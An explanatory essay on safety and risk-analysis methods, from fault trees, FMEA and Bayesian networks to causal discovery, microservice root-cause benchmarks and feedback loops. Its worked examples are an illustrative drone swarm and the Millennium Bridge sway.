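| Filter | Spacing | Outcome | Probability per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the position | Wide or bunched | No effect | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
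| Accepts the position | Wide | Corrections die out | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.0008 |
| Accepts the position | Bunched | Collision | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002 |

The collision has the same probability as before because the events are the same. But the event tree also includes the near miss in the second row, which is four times as likely as the collision and could give the operators some warning if they recorded it.

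Engineers often use fault trees and event trees together in probabilistic risk assessment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale application of both. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (Tolo and Andrews, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. Component data supply the probabilities of the basic events, fault trees use these to calculate the probability that each subsystem fails, and those results become the branch probabilities in an event tree for the whole system.

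A bow-tie diagram joins the two trees at a single event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. For the swarm, the middle event might be "a drone acts on a false position", which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Measures that prevent this event, such as a stricter filter, go on the left, and those that limit the damage afterwards, such as wider spacing, go on the right.

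### Failure-mode tables

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the components. The analyst lists each component, the ways it can fail (its failure modes) and how each failure would affect the system.

Vesely and colleagues illustrate this with two amplifiers in parallel, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing. If the pair stopped working only when both amplifiers failed independently, the probability would be one in a million. But the effect depends on how an amplifier fails. In 90% of failures its circuit goes open, and the other amplifier keeps working. In 5% it short-circuits, which disables the pair. The remaining 5% cover 28 other modes, which the analyst cautiously assumes also disable the pair. The probability that a single failure disables the pair is then 2 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0002, which is 200 times the first estimate. FMEA can therefore reveal some interactions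 between components, but only those triggered by the failure of one component.

Part of a table for the swarm might look like this:

| Component | Failure mode | Effect on the drone | Effect on the swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position receiver | Reports a wrong position | Steers off course unless the filter rejects the reading | Neighbours correct towards the drone |
| Filter | Accepts an implausible position | Steers off course | Neighbours correct towards the drone |
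| Radio | Stops transmitting | None at first | Neighbours no longer know where the drone is |
| Motor | Stops | Falls | Leaves a gap in the formation |

If the false position comes from a forged signal, this table has no row for the collision. The receiver correctly reports the signal it received, the filter and the controllers work as designed, and bunching is not a failure of any one component. Listing more components would not help, because none has failed.

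Failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA) extends the table to attacks. Kaloudi and Li explain that it draws its threats from STRIDE, a widely used checklist that includes spoofing, tampering and denial of service. A row for a spoofed position signal would improve the swarm's table. However, the analyst still examines components one at a time for ways an attacker could misuse them, and Kaloudi and Li conclude that FMVEA leaves out interactions between components. They add that it cannot deal with components that learn, because the inner workings of those components are opaque.

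*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI and lists "emergent collective behavior" as a failure to consider in multi-agent systems. That entry may remind analysts to look for such behaviour, but they still need another way to find out which interaction would produce it.

### Aven's unified framework

Safety engineers and security specialists have traditionally used different methods, the former for accidents and the latter for attacks. Aven (2007), in *A unified framework for risk and vulnerability analysis*, proposed a single procedure for both. According to *Risk versus vulnerability* (2010), a review of the paper, it has eight steps:

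1. Choose the functions to analyse and how to measure their performance.
2. Define the systems that perform those functions.
3. Identify the sources of harm, which may be threats (attacks), hazards (accidents) or opportunities (events such as a maintenance shutdown that give a threat or hazard its chance).
4. Analyse the uncertainty about the sources.
5. Analyse the consequences and the uncertainty about them.
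6. Describe the risks and vulnerabilities.
7. Evaluate them.
8. Identify possible measures, and return to step 3.

Aven defines risk as the possible consequences together with the uncertainty about them. Vulnerability is the same combination, given a particular source of risk. In the drone example, the risk of a collision is 0.0002 per flight, but the swarm's vulnerability to a false position is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

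The analyst searches both forwards and backwards. Aven also treats a probability as a measure of the assessor's uncertainty, not as a property of the system. On this view, the 0.2 for bunching expresses how strongly the assessor expects it. Readers therefore need to know whether the figure comes from a thousand recorded flights or a guess.

Kaloudi and Li credit the framework with handling uncertainty, but they object that it relies on static event trees and fault trees, which suit linear systems without complex interactions. Their ratings are judgements based on earlier literature, and they had not yet tried the methods on a real swarm.

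### Causes as boxes

These methods all treat a cause as a discrete event, which either occurs or does not, in a chain without loops. *Can Complexity-Thinking Methods Contribute to Improving Occupational Safety in Industry 4.0?* (2019) groups fault trees, event trees and bow-ties together because each follows failures as they spread from event to event. Fault trees have no loops by definition. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe them as acyclic graphs, as does the more recent *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026).

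In the drone example, bunching enters the tree as a box with a probability of 0.2. The box doesn't show how bunching makes the drones' corrections build up. If the analyst changed the label on C to "batteries low" and kept the 0.2, the rest of the diagram and the calculation would be the same.

The box also treats bunching as either present or absent. Spacing varies continuously, so the analyst has to pick a distance below which the swarm counts as bunched, and the probability depends on that choice. The corrections may also push the drones closer together, but an arrow from the corrections back to the bunching would complete a loop, which the rules forbid.

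This affects which remedies an engineer is likely to consider. Halving the probability of A, B or C halves the probability of a collision, so an engineer using the tree has good reason to improve the receivers, tighten the filter or spread the drones out. But it might be better to make each drone correct more gently, so that disturbances die out even in a bunched swarm. A, B and C would then be just as probable as before but would no longer lead to a collision. An engineer who only looked for events to make less likely would overlook this change.

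Standard fault trees are also built on the assumption that an additional failure never prevents a system failure, a property Ruijters and Stoelinga call coherence. In a swarm, a broken radio could stop the chain of corrections and so prevent the collision. Some extended fault trees allow for this. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that such a result often indicates a mistake in the model, but in a swarm it may be correct.

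Most importantly, an analyst can only draw the AND gate if they already know or suspect that A, B and C together lead to a collision. Ordinary engineering knowledge is usually enough for a broken pump, but with a swarm somebody has to study the interaction first, for example by simulating it.

### What the methods do well

Fault trees are easy to inspect, and a critic can dispute a particular gate or number without rejecting the rest. They work well for hardware because parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure, and a tree shows how much a spare part would help. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) reports that an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that it discouraged the agency from doing more such calculations. NASA relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods instead. It came to appreciate fault trees and probabilistic risk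 assessment only after the Challenger accident in 1986.

A fault tree can include harm in which no component fails. Vesely and colleagues distinguish a failure from a fault, which they define as any undesirable state of a component, including correct operation at the wrong time. They give the example of General Beauregard, who sent three messengers with successive versions of an order during the American Civil War. All three arrived, but in the wrong sequence, which harmed his side in the battle. Although no messenger failed, "messages arrive out of order" can be an event in a fault tree. The 1981 handbook also warns that new failure modes can appear when engineers connect subsystems from different suppliers, and advises against splitting a control system into pieces for analysis.

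Analysts can handle dependent events in several ways. The simplest is to add a common cause, such as a manufacturing defect shared by a pump and its spare, as a basic event that can disable both. Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that the fault tree alone cannot reveal such causes, so experts have to look for them.

Dynamic fault trees add gates for order and dependence. A priority-AND gate requires its inputs to occur in a given sequence, a functional-dependency gate makes one event trigger others, and a spare gate represents replacements. Suppose a switch turns on a backup when the main unit fails. The switch's failure is harmful if it happens before the main unit fails, but harmless if the switch has already turned on the backup. Unlike an ordinary fault tree, a dynamic one can distinguish these cases. It also requires much more computation, because a common method of solving dynamic trees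 tracks every combination of failed parts, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts. For the drones, a priority-AND gate could require the bunching to come before the false position. The tree could not represent the mutual corrections, because Ruijters and Stoelinga exclude events that depend on themselves, directly or indirectly.

Tolo and Andrews go further with Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory. The analyst builds a separate model of each group of dependent events, calculates how likely they are to occur together, and puts those joint probabilities back into the tree. In their example, three components share a load, and if either of two stops, the third has to work beyond its best operating range and becomes more likely to fail. An analyst could likewise simulate the swarm's corrections and enter the result in the tree. That would probably give a better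 estimate of the risk, but anyone who wanted to know why the drones collided would have to look at the simulation.

### Leveson's criticism

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson thinks such repairs do not go far enough. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that fault trees, bow-ties and standard probabilistic risk assessment rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are "no longer complete". These methods treat safety as preventing component failures. But software does not wear out, and it usually contributes to an accident by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. She thinks more and more losses come from interactions among components that all work as designed.

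Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, and warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. An automatic system then closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which burns off waste gas, but this also trapped the gas in the reactor. The pressure rose too fast for the relief valves, and the reactor exploded. Leveson stresses that the protection devices had all worked as designed.

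A fault tree could represent much of this. If the top event is "reactor bursts", its immediate causes are a build-up of gas and an outlet that cannot release it fast enough. The outlet may be closed because a valve is stuck or because the protection system has closed it at the wrong time, which Vesely and colleagues would call a command fault. The build-up of gas is harder to anticipate. Tests had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. Since everyone believed the reaction was impossible, an analyst would probably have left it out of the tree. This is a serious weakness, but any method that depends on what the analysts know could share it.

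Leveson's point about software is stronger. The 0.1 for the drones' filter is the proportion of false positions that fall within the permitted range, not a failure rate. It would stay the same even if the filter ran perfectly, so reducing it means changing what the filter is required to do, not making the filter more reliable. Jackson and colleagues raise a related problem for AI. Classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can largely specify in advance how a system can fail, and this assumption is a poor fit for language models that operate in open-ended surroundings.

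Leveson says she wants to extend the old assumptions, not discard them, and her approach still covers component failures. She also claims that no attempt to extend the traditional techniques to software has succeeded in practice, but she does not say which attempts she means. She describes only one comparison in detail, between her own method, which models safety as a control problem, and HAZOP, in which a team looks for deviations such as "no flow". That comparison does not show how a well-drawn fault tree would have performed. Her criticism applies most clearly to FMEA, which has no row for harm that occurs without a failed component, and less to fault trees, which can include such harm once an analyst has thought of it.

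*Safety Risk Management Methodologies* (2026), from the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, takes a more moderate position. It considers linear causal chains suitable for complicated systems such as jet engines, but generally not for complex ones, whose parts interact unpredictably. It gives a nuclear power plant as one example of a complex system, although fault trees proved their value in the nuclear industry. Fault trees work well for the plant's pumps and valves, even if they don't work well for the organisation that runs it.

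## Bayesian networks and causal graphs

The fault tree's collision probability of 0.0002 per flight holds only if the false position (A), the permissive filter (B) and the bunching (C) are independent. A Bayesian network does not need that assumption. It consists of a graph, in which arrows join the variables without forming a loop, and a table for each variable. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing directly to it, and its table gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

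Under the standard definition, which *An Efficient Algorithm for Computing Interventional Distributions in Latent Variable Causal Models* (2012) restates, the probability of any complete set of values is the product of the matching table entries:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula works because, once we know the values of a variable's parents, only the variables downstream of it can give us more information about it.

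### A shared cause

Suppose that 5% of the swarm's flights take place in a built-up area (W). Buildings reflect satellite signals, so false positions are more common there. Correct readings also jump about more, so the operators widen the filter's permitted range, and the drones fly closer together to fit between the buildings. The analyst draws arrows from W to A, B and C, and from those three to the collision. All the figures are illustrative:

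| Event | Built-up area | Elsewhere | All flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| False position (A) | 0.15 | 0.0026 | 0.01 |
| Permissive filter (B) | 0.5 | 0.079 | 0.1 |
| Bunching (C) | 0.8 | 0.168 | 0.2 |
| Collision (A, B and C) | 0.06 | 0.000035 | 0.0030 |

Within each kind of flight the three events are independent, so the analyst can multiply their probabilities. Over all flights, the probability of a collision is 0.05 × 0.06 + 0.95 × 0.000035, or about 0.0030. That is about one flight in 330, roughly fifteen times the earlier figure of one in 5,000. Yet A, B and C are each as common as before, so an analyst who checked the fault tree's inputs against flight records would find nothing wrong with them. Drawing a separate fault tree for each kind of flight would give the same answer as the network, but the analyst would have to think of W first.

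The same network serves for prediction and diagnosis. To predict, the analyst works from causes to effects: in a built-up area, the probability of a collision is 0.06. To diagnose, the analyst works back from an effect with Bayes' theorem:

P(W | collision) = P(collision | W) × P(W) / P(collision) = 0.06 × 0.05 / 0.00303 ≈ 0.99

So after a collision, the swarm was almost certainly in a built-up area. An analyst can also use diagnosis to compare rival explanations. In the fault tree, either a broken receiver (probability 0.004) or a forged signal (0.006) can cause a false position. If we ignore W, observing a false position raises the probability of a forged signal to about 0.6. If a mechanic then finds a broken receiver, that probability drops back to 0.006, because the receiver already explains the false position.

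Kaloudi and Li say that Bayesian networks handle uncertainty well but cannot identify how likely components are to depend on one another. This objection is too strong, because a network can represent such a dependence, as the drones' network does. But they are right that the method does not help an analyst discover the dependence, since nothing in it would have led the analyst to W.

### Seeing and doing

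The drones bunch on 20% of all flights, but on 64% of flights with a false position, because most of those flights are in built-up areas. If engineers sent false positions on flights chosen at random, the drones would bunch on only 20% of those flights, because sending a false position does not move a flight into a built-up area.

Judea Pearl's do-operator expresses the difference. P(C | A) is the probability of bunching when we see a false position, and P(C | do(A)) is the probability when somebody brings one about. To make such an intervention in a graph, as *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) explains, the analyst deletes the arrows into A, fixes its value, and multiplies the remaining table entries as before. For the collision this gives:

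- Seeing a false position: P(collision | A) = 0.00303 / 0.01 ≈ 0.30
- Causing a false position: P(collision | do(A)) = 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.079 × 0.168 ≈ 0.033

Treating the first figure as the effect of a false position would overstate that effect about ninefold. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which X and Y always copy a common cause that occurs with probability p. Observing X makes Y certain, but forcing X to occur leaves the probability of Y at p.

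This matters most when an engineer chooses a repair. Suppose nobody records where the flights take place. The analyst sees that false positions occur on 3.2% of flights with bunching and 0.45% of flights without it, and draws an arrow from C to A. This arrow reproduces the joint record of A and C exactly. An engineer who reads it as causal would expect spreading the drones out to cut false positions from 1% of flights to 0.45%. The rate would stay at 1%, because the buildings would still reflect the signals. An arrow from A to C would fit the record equally well, but would wrongly imply that better receivers reduce bunching.

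The data alone cannot settle which arrow is right. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* points out that the effect of an intervention depends on the causal model and not only on the probabilities it generates. *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018) shows how much a causal reading adds for three yes-or-no variables. Seven numbers describe their joint probabilities. If the arrows are causal, the same network also predicts the results of six interventions on one variable and twelve on two, which would otherwise take thirty more numbers to describe.

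Even with a correct causal network, the analyst must still decide which real action counts as which intervention. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, note that an action presumably has to change its target in the right way and leave the other mechanisms unchanged. Ordering the drones to fly further apart may fail that condition, since it could also weaken their radio contact.

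### Learning the graph from data

Analysts often draw the graph from their own knowledge of the system. Causal discovery is a family of methods that try to learn it from data instead. The best known is the PC algorithm, which takes its name from the first names of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Applied to the drones' flight records, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Join every pair of variables with a line.
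2. Remove a line if the two variables are independent, or become independent once a third is known. A and C are independent among flights in built-up areas and among flights elsewhere, so their line goes.
3. Look for pairs that are independent in general but dependent once a third variable is known, and point both arrows at the third. Broken receivers and forged signals are such a pair, because each makes the other less likely among flights with a false position.
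4. Work out any further directions that these arrows imply.

Some lines may remain undirected. The pattern of dependence in the data is the same whether W causes both A and C, or A causes W and W causes C.

The philosopher Papineau (2025) describes causal inference as resting on two bridge principles. The first lets us infer causal connections from correlations, and the second lets us infer missing connections from missing correlations. The first fails if the data omit a common cause. Without a record of W, the algorithm would keep the line between A and C. Some methods, such as FCI, allow for hidden common causes, but PC does not.

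The second principle is faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only where the structure of the graph makes them so. Control systems can violate this assumption because they cancel disturbances by design, although its defenders argue that two causal paths could cancel exactly only by coincidence. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) uses the economist Milton Friedman's example of a good thermostat, which turns the furnace up as the weather gets colder, so the indoor temperature hardly changes. An observer would find the indoor temperature uncorrelated with both the weather and the furnace, although both affect it.

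Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller of this kind. It tries to hold a variable P at zero against a disturbance D by adjusting its output O. P is the sum of O and D, and the controller changes O at a rate of −100 × P. The direct causal links therefore run from D to P, from O to P and from P back to O. The correlations were:

| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
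|---|---|---|
| O and P | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| D and P | Yes | 0.043 |
| D and O | No, only through P | −0.999 |

The first two correlations are too small to distinguish from zero. In a drone that holds its height, P could stand for the height, D for the wind and O for the motors' correction. An algorithm that assumed faithfulness would connect the wind directly to the motors and leave out the height. Neither more data nor small changes to the controller would correct this error. Experiments can still reveal the links, though Kennaway notes that for some of these systems the sign of a link is a lack of correlation between the value an experimenter imposes and the variable under control.

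There may be similar cases in living cells. *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data* (2013) examined measurements of signalling proteins, including some from experiments that altered the proteins' activity or abundance. If the protein Mek influences the protein Erk, as the consensus holds, the data violate faithfulness, and they also show evidence of feedback.

This is a serious problem for tracing emergent misbehaviour. While the drones' mutual corrections work, the spacing stays nearly constant, so records of safe flights contain little trace of the links that later produce the collision. Interactions can also hide causes without any feedback. In another puzzle from *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships*, a general sends a one-bit message through two lieutenants, one of whom is a traitor. The general can give each lieutenant a bit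 so that the message is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Changing either bit changes the message, but seeing one bit reveals nothing about it, so an algorithm that compared variables two at a time would find no link.

### Tests on cloud software

Cloud software is a good place to test these methods because researchers can break a known part and see whether a method finds it. Many large online services consist of microservices, small programs that call one another over a network. Monitoring tools record metrics for each microservice, such as processor use, memory use and response time. A typical causal method learns a graph from these metrics and ranks the microservices with a scoring rule such as PageRank, which Google first used to rank web pages.

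Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, tested both steps. They first ran nine discovery methods on artificial data with known causal graphs. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of the method's arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows it finds. A perfect score is 1. With default settings, the best score was 0.54 on graphs of ten variables and 0.38 on graphs of fifty. Every method had trouble with the direction of the arrows, which an engineer needs to know when choosing a repair.

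They then tested 21 root-cause methods, some of which build no graph, on artificial data and on three demonstration systems: the shops Online Boutique and Sock Shop, and the 64-service booking system Train Ticket. The faults included overloaded processors, memory leaks and network delays. Most methods that combined an ordinary discovery algorithm with a scoring rule did little or no better than picking a service at random. For processor faults in Train Ticket, PC with PageRank scored 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as random choice. BARO, which builds no graph and ranks metrics by how far they depart from normal, scored 0.90.

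A few causal methods did much better. CIRCA, which checks each metric against its parents in the graph, scored 0.66 on the same faults when given the exact time of the failure. When Pham and colleagues gave it a time one minute late, its score fell to 0, while BARO's fell only to 0.81.

Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RCAEval*, enlarged the collection to 735 failures of 11 types, including bugs in the code. Pham (2026), in *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis*, used it to compare 13 methods, among them a new one called CIE. The table gives some of the results, averaged over the fault types:

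| Method | Graph | True service ranked first | True service in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIE | None | 68% | 91% |
| CIRCA | Learned from data | 56% | 87% |
| DoWhy-GCM | Learned from data | 49% | 55% |
| BARO | None | 19% | 74% |
| PC with PageRank | Learned from data | 9% | 21% |
| Simple-Traversal | Supplied by the researcher | 9% | 24% |

The last row suggests that knowing the dependencies between services is not enough to identify the right one. Simple-Traversal was given the real dependencies and still rarely identified the right service.

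CIE is based on the observation that the most abnormal service is often not the faulty one. If a service calls another ten times in a row, and each call takes 20 milliseconds too long, the caller is 200 milliseconds late. CIE therefore looks for a service that is abnormal both inside, for instance in its memory use, and outside, for instance in its response time. A service affected only by another's fault should look abnormal only from outside. Pham acknowledges that repeated requests, growing queues and competition for shared machines can break this rule, and the separation failed in about a third of the cases. Repeated requests and growing queues are also what sustains a retry storm. CIE was more accurate, at 81%, when it used only the first tenth of the data after a failure, probably because the symptoms had not yet spread.

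*What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) audits 16 methods on three families of benchmarks and gives reasons to distrust any single ranking. In 7 of 23 comparisons between published methods, the order reversed on at least one of the systems behind the overall score. CIRCA led another method, RCD, by 32 percentage points on one data table of Sock Shop failures, but trailed it by 10 on a different table of the same failures. With a newer version of one software library, the CausalRCA method failed without warning and returned the metrics in the order of the input file, which the benchmark would score as a diagnosis.

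The audit also helps explain BARO's uneven record. BARO ranked the right service first in 74% of the Online Boutique failures in the first data release, but in only 14% in the second. The second release added measurements of disk activity, and BARO ranked the database's disk first in 77 of 90 cases, whatever the real fault was. PC with PageRank was more consistent, with weak results in both the 2024 and 2026 comparisons, although the two share an author and much of their data.

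Results on one kind of system may not carry over to another. Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested 24 methods in *Beyond Microservices* on a system that serves a large language model from eight GPU machines. Methods that combined several kinds of data did best, the performance of those that used only metrics varied with the type of fault, and those that traced individual requests largely failed.

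Language models can also diagnose failures themselves. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), eleven models investigated failures with standard diagnostic tools, and the best scores were 0.78 on Online Boutique and 0.68 on Train Ticket. But in about a third of the Online Boutique cases, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all the evidence for it.

These benchmarks have another limitation for studying emergent misbehaviour. The researchers cause each failure by injecting a fault into a service, so the right answer is a faulty part. A method could score perfectly and still reveal nothing useful about misbehaviour that arises when every service works as designed.

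### Loops

A Bayesian network cannot represent the drones' mutual corrections as a loop, because its formula would no longer give valid probabilities. Suppose drone 1 and drone 2 can each swerve or fly straight, and each does what the other does with probability 0.9. If we draw arrows both ways and multiply the table entries, the four possible combinations get 0.81, 0.81, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 1.64 instead of 1.

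Some causal models allow loops. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2025) models each variable as a weighted sum of the others plus random noise. Its method produces a shortlist of possible root causes from normal data and a single abnormal reading, without needing the graph. If the graph has no loops and there is one root cause, the list in principle contains only that cause. Otherwise it can also include any parents of the root cause that lie on a loop with it. For example, if drones 1 and 2 respond to each other and drone 1 receives a false position, the list includes both drones, and if every drone in the swarm responds to every other, it includes them all.

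Their method did better than the other methods in simulations with loops, but on most of the real data they all performed about equally well. It also assumes that, apart from the root causes, the variables influence one another in the same way during the failure as before it. This assumption is doubtful for the swarm, because bunching changes how strongly the drones affect one another.

The more common solution is a dynamic Bayesian network, which removes loops in the same way as for Halpern's definition, by making a separate copy of each variable for every time step. The arrows then point only forwards in time. The analyst usually specifies one set of probability tables and reuses it at every time step.

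The tables and calculations can become very large. Suppose the analyst sorts each drone's distance from its proper place into ten bands, and each drone responds to five neighbours. The table for one drone then needs a million rows, one for every combination of its own last band and its neighbours' bands. With eight neighbours it needs a billion. A formula can replace the table, but the calculation remains difficult because after a few steps every drone's position may depend on every other's. An exact answer for ten drones could require tracking ten billion combinations. Analysts therefore often estimate the answer from many random runs, which makes the network little different from a simulation. They also have to choose a time step too short for a correction to travel from one drone to another and back, or the loop reappears inside that step.

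A change in the system's structure is harder to handle, because reusing the same tables assumes that the same variables affect one another throughout. Kaloudi and Li note that analysts build a Bayesian network by hand from their understanding of the system, and have to rebuild it if the system changes or they want to model a different risk. In the swarm, the structure changes during flight as drones move in and out of one another's range. The analyst could draw an arrow from every drone to every other and let each arrow's effect depend on the distance between the two drones, but a hundred drones would then need 9,900 arrows between each moment and the next.

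Even a network of that size would not directly show whether the corrections die out or grow. That depends on the loop gain, the factor by which each trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance, and no single table contains it.

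## Feedback loops and thresholds

For a simplified swarm, the loop gain is easy to calculate. Suppose each drone moves off its proper place by 0.3 of each neighbour's deviation, all the drones have the same number of neighbours, and a false position pushes one drone 1 m out of place for a single round (all figures illustrative). If that drone has three neighbours, each of them moves 0.3 m, which makes 0.9 m in total. In the next round their own neighbours respond, and the total is 0.81 m. Each trip round the loop multiplies the total deviation by the same factor:

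loop gain = 0.3 × number of neighbours

With three neighbours the gain is 0.9, and the 1 m error shrinks to about 0.35 m in ten rounds. With four, the gain is 1.2, and the error grows to about 6.2 m in the same number of rounds. In a real swarm, drones at the edge have fewer neighbours than those in the middle and move less, so some gaps between drones close as the deviations grow.

Every disturbance dies out if the gain is below the threshold of 1 and grows if the gain is above it. Bunching is dangerous because it gives each drone an extra neighbour, which is enough to raise the gain above 1 even though no drone has changed its behaviour.

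The false position is the trigger and ends after the first round, while the gain is the sustaining condition. If the gain is above 1, the size of the trigger matters little. At a gain of 1.2, an error of 1 cm exceeds 1 m after 26 rounds, and a gust of wind could easily cause that initial error. The fault tree would leave out such collisions because its AND gate requires a false position. Eliminating false positions might therefore only delay the crash until the next gust.

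### Simulation as causal analysis

Most systems are too irregular for this kind of arithmetic, so analysts simulate them. They write a rule for each part, choose a starting state and have a computer apply the rules repeatedly. If no rule refers to the whole system, any pattern in the whole must come from interactions between the parts. The analysts then change only one rule and rerun the simulation. Each change is an intervention, and by comparing the runs they can answer a counterfactual question that nobody could answer by testing the real swarm after the crash.

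For the drones, four runs give these results:

| Neighbours | Response to each neighbour's deviation | Loop gain | 1 m error after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.35 m |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 6.2 m |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.11 m |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 6.2 m |

Adding a neighbour makes a safe swarm dangerous, and a gentler response makes the bunched swarm safe again. But the second and last rows show the same result under different rules, so investigators who recorded only the total deviation could not tell whether the drones had bunched or responded too strongly. A simulation that reproduces an accident therefore shows that its rules could have caused it, but other rules might have caused it too. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and it is a large part of the dispute over London's Millennium Bridge.

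### The Millennium Bridge

The Millennium Bridge is a long, light footbridge over the Thames. When it opened in 2000, it began to sway from side to side under a large crowd, with accelerations of up to about a quarter of gravity. The authorities closed it, and the engineering firm Arup had groups of its employees walk across in growing numbers. The swaying began abruptly when the group reached about 165 people. Arup then fixed the problem by fitting dampers, devices that absorb the energy of a vibration.

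No part of the bridge had broken, and the people on it were only walking. A walker's sideways push is about a tenth as strong as the downward push, and engineers had assumed that the sideways pushes of people walking out of step would roughly cancel.

According to the usual explanation, the people did not stay out of step. A slight sway led some of them to time their steps to it, their pushes then arrived in rhythm and increased the sway, and the larger sway drew in more walkers. Abdulrehem and Ott (2008), in *Low Dimensional Description of Pedestrian-Induced Oscillation of the Millennium Bridge*, simplified an earlier model of this process. Each walker has a preferred stride frequency, and the movement of the bridge speeds up or slows down the next step. If the average stride frequency matches the frequency of the bridge, synchronised swaying begins at this number of walkers:

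N = 8MΔε / (ΩFβ)

Here M is the effective mass of the bridge, Δ the spread in people's stride frequencies, ε the damping rate and Ω the frequency of the bridge. F is the sideways force of a step, and β measures how strongly the sway alters a walker's timing. The spread matters because people with very different stride frequencies are harder to bring into step. With Abdulrehem and Ott's values the formula gives 73 walkers, but β is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and they knew of no experiment that had measured it directly.

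Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, argue that attributing the bridge's sway to synchrony among pedestrians reverses cause and effect. On their account, people trying to keep their balance start the sway, and any synchrony is a consequence of it.

The mechanism is easiest to see with two people, one standing on the left foot and the other on the right. A foot planted to the left of the body pushes the deck left, and a foot planted to the right pushes it right, so on a still bridge the two pushes cancel. If the deck moves left, it carries the first person's foot further out from under the body and brings the second person's foot further in. The first person then pushes harder and the second less hard, which leaves a net push in the direction the deck is already moving. Averaged over many steps, these pushes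 add energy to the sway even if everyone walks at a different pace.

Damping removes energy from a vibration, so a walker who adds energy contributes negative damping. Belykh and colleagues write the total as

total damping = c₀ + N × σ̄

where c₀ is the damping of the empty bridge, N the number of walkers and σ̄ the average contribution per walker, which is usually negative. The total reaches zero at the critical number

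N = −c₀ / σ̄

and beyond it the sway grows exponentially. Zero total damping is the bridge's equivalent of a loop gain of 1. In their simulations c₀ is 29,251 newton-seconds per metre, so if the bridge becomes unstable at 165 people, each must contribute about −177 on average.

The physicist Brian Josephson had suggested something similar four days after the opening, in a letter saying that the problem had "little to do with crowds walking in step". He compared the crowd to people who all stand up in a small boat and make it rock more as they try to steady themselves.

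### Evidence for the two explanations

Belykh and colleagues reviewed almost 30 bridges that have swayed under crowds. For most of them, nobody has reported evidence that people walked in step, though this may only be because nobody measured their footsteps. The most definitive study estimated that 20% of the crowd walked in time with the motion. A well-known video of the Millennium Bridge's opening day shows people rocking together, but Belykh and colleagues point out that this does not establish that their feet landed together, since anyone struggling to balance will rock with the deck.

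The Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol provides stronger evidence. Sensors recorded its movement as crowds returned from a balloon festival, and it swayed in two modes at once, which are patterns of vibration that each have their own frequency. Neither frequency matched the average walking pace. This is hard to explain if the sway depends on people falling into step with the bridge, since nobody can keep step with two rhythms at once.

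Belykh and colleagues also simulated the bridge with three models of walking:

- Model 1 fixes the timing of everyone's steps, so synchrony is impossible. Walkers adjust only how far to the side they place each foot.
- Model 2 adds one rule to Model 1, by which sideways movement slightly changes when the next step lands.
- Model 3 describes walking differently, and its walkers fall into step easily.

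The simulations added walkers one at a time, up to 275. In all three models, the sway began to grow rapidly at about the point where total damping fell below zero. In Model 1 it then grew without limit, which is unrealistic. In Models 2 and 3, the walkers became more coordinated after the sway had started, and the sway levelled off. Model 1 shows that a crowd can shake a bridge without synchrony, and the comparison with Model 2 suggests that changes in the walkers' timing affect how large the sway becomes more than whether it begins.

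Model 3 had earlier seemed to support the older explanation. Belykh, Jeter and Belykh (2016) concluded in *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* that a large sway required walkers to fall into step, though they already doubted that this started the sway. The later paper attributes the difference to how the researchers had run the model. They had put a fixed number of people on the bridge and run the simulation for a long time before trying a larger crowd. Once a run has settled, a large sway and a synchronised crowd appear together, and the averages don't show which came first. Adding walkers gradually revealed the order. Igor Belykh, who co-wrote both papers, says in the University of Bristol's *The London Millennium Bridge wobble finally explained* that he had long tried to apply synchronisation theory to bridges and saw a different explanation only after working with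 colleagues at Bristol.

Any feedback loop can mislead an analyst about the direction of causation. If the data are averages over a period longer than a few passes around the loop, its variables rise and fall together, and a causal arrow in either direction will fit the data. Investigators need records detailed enough to show the first few passes.

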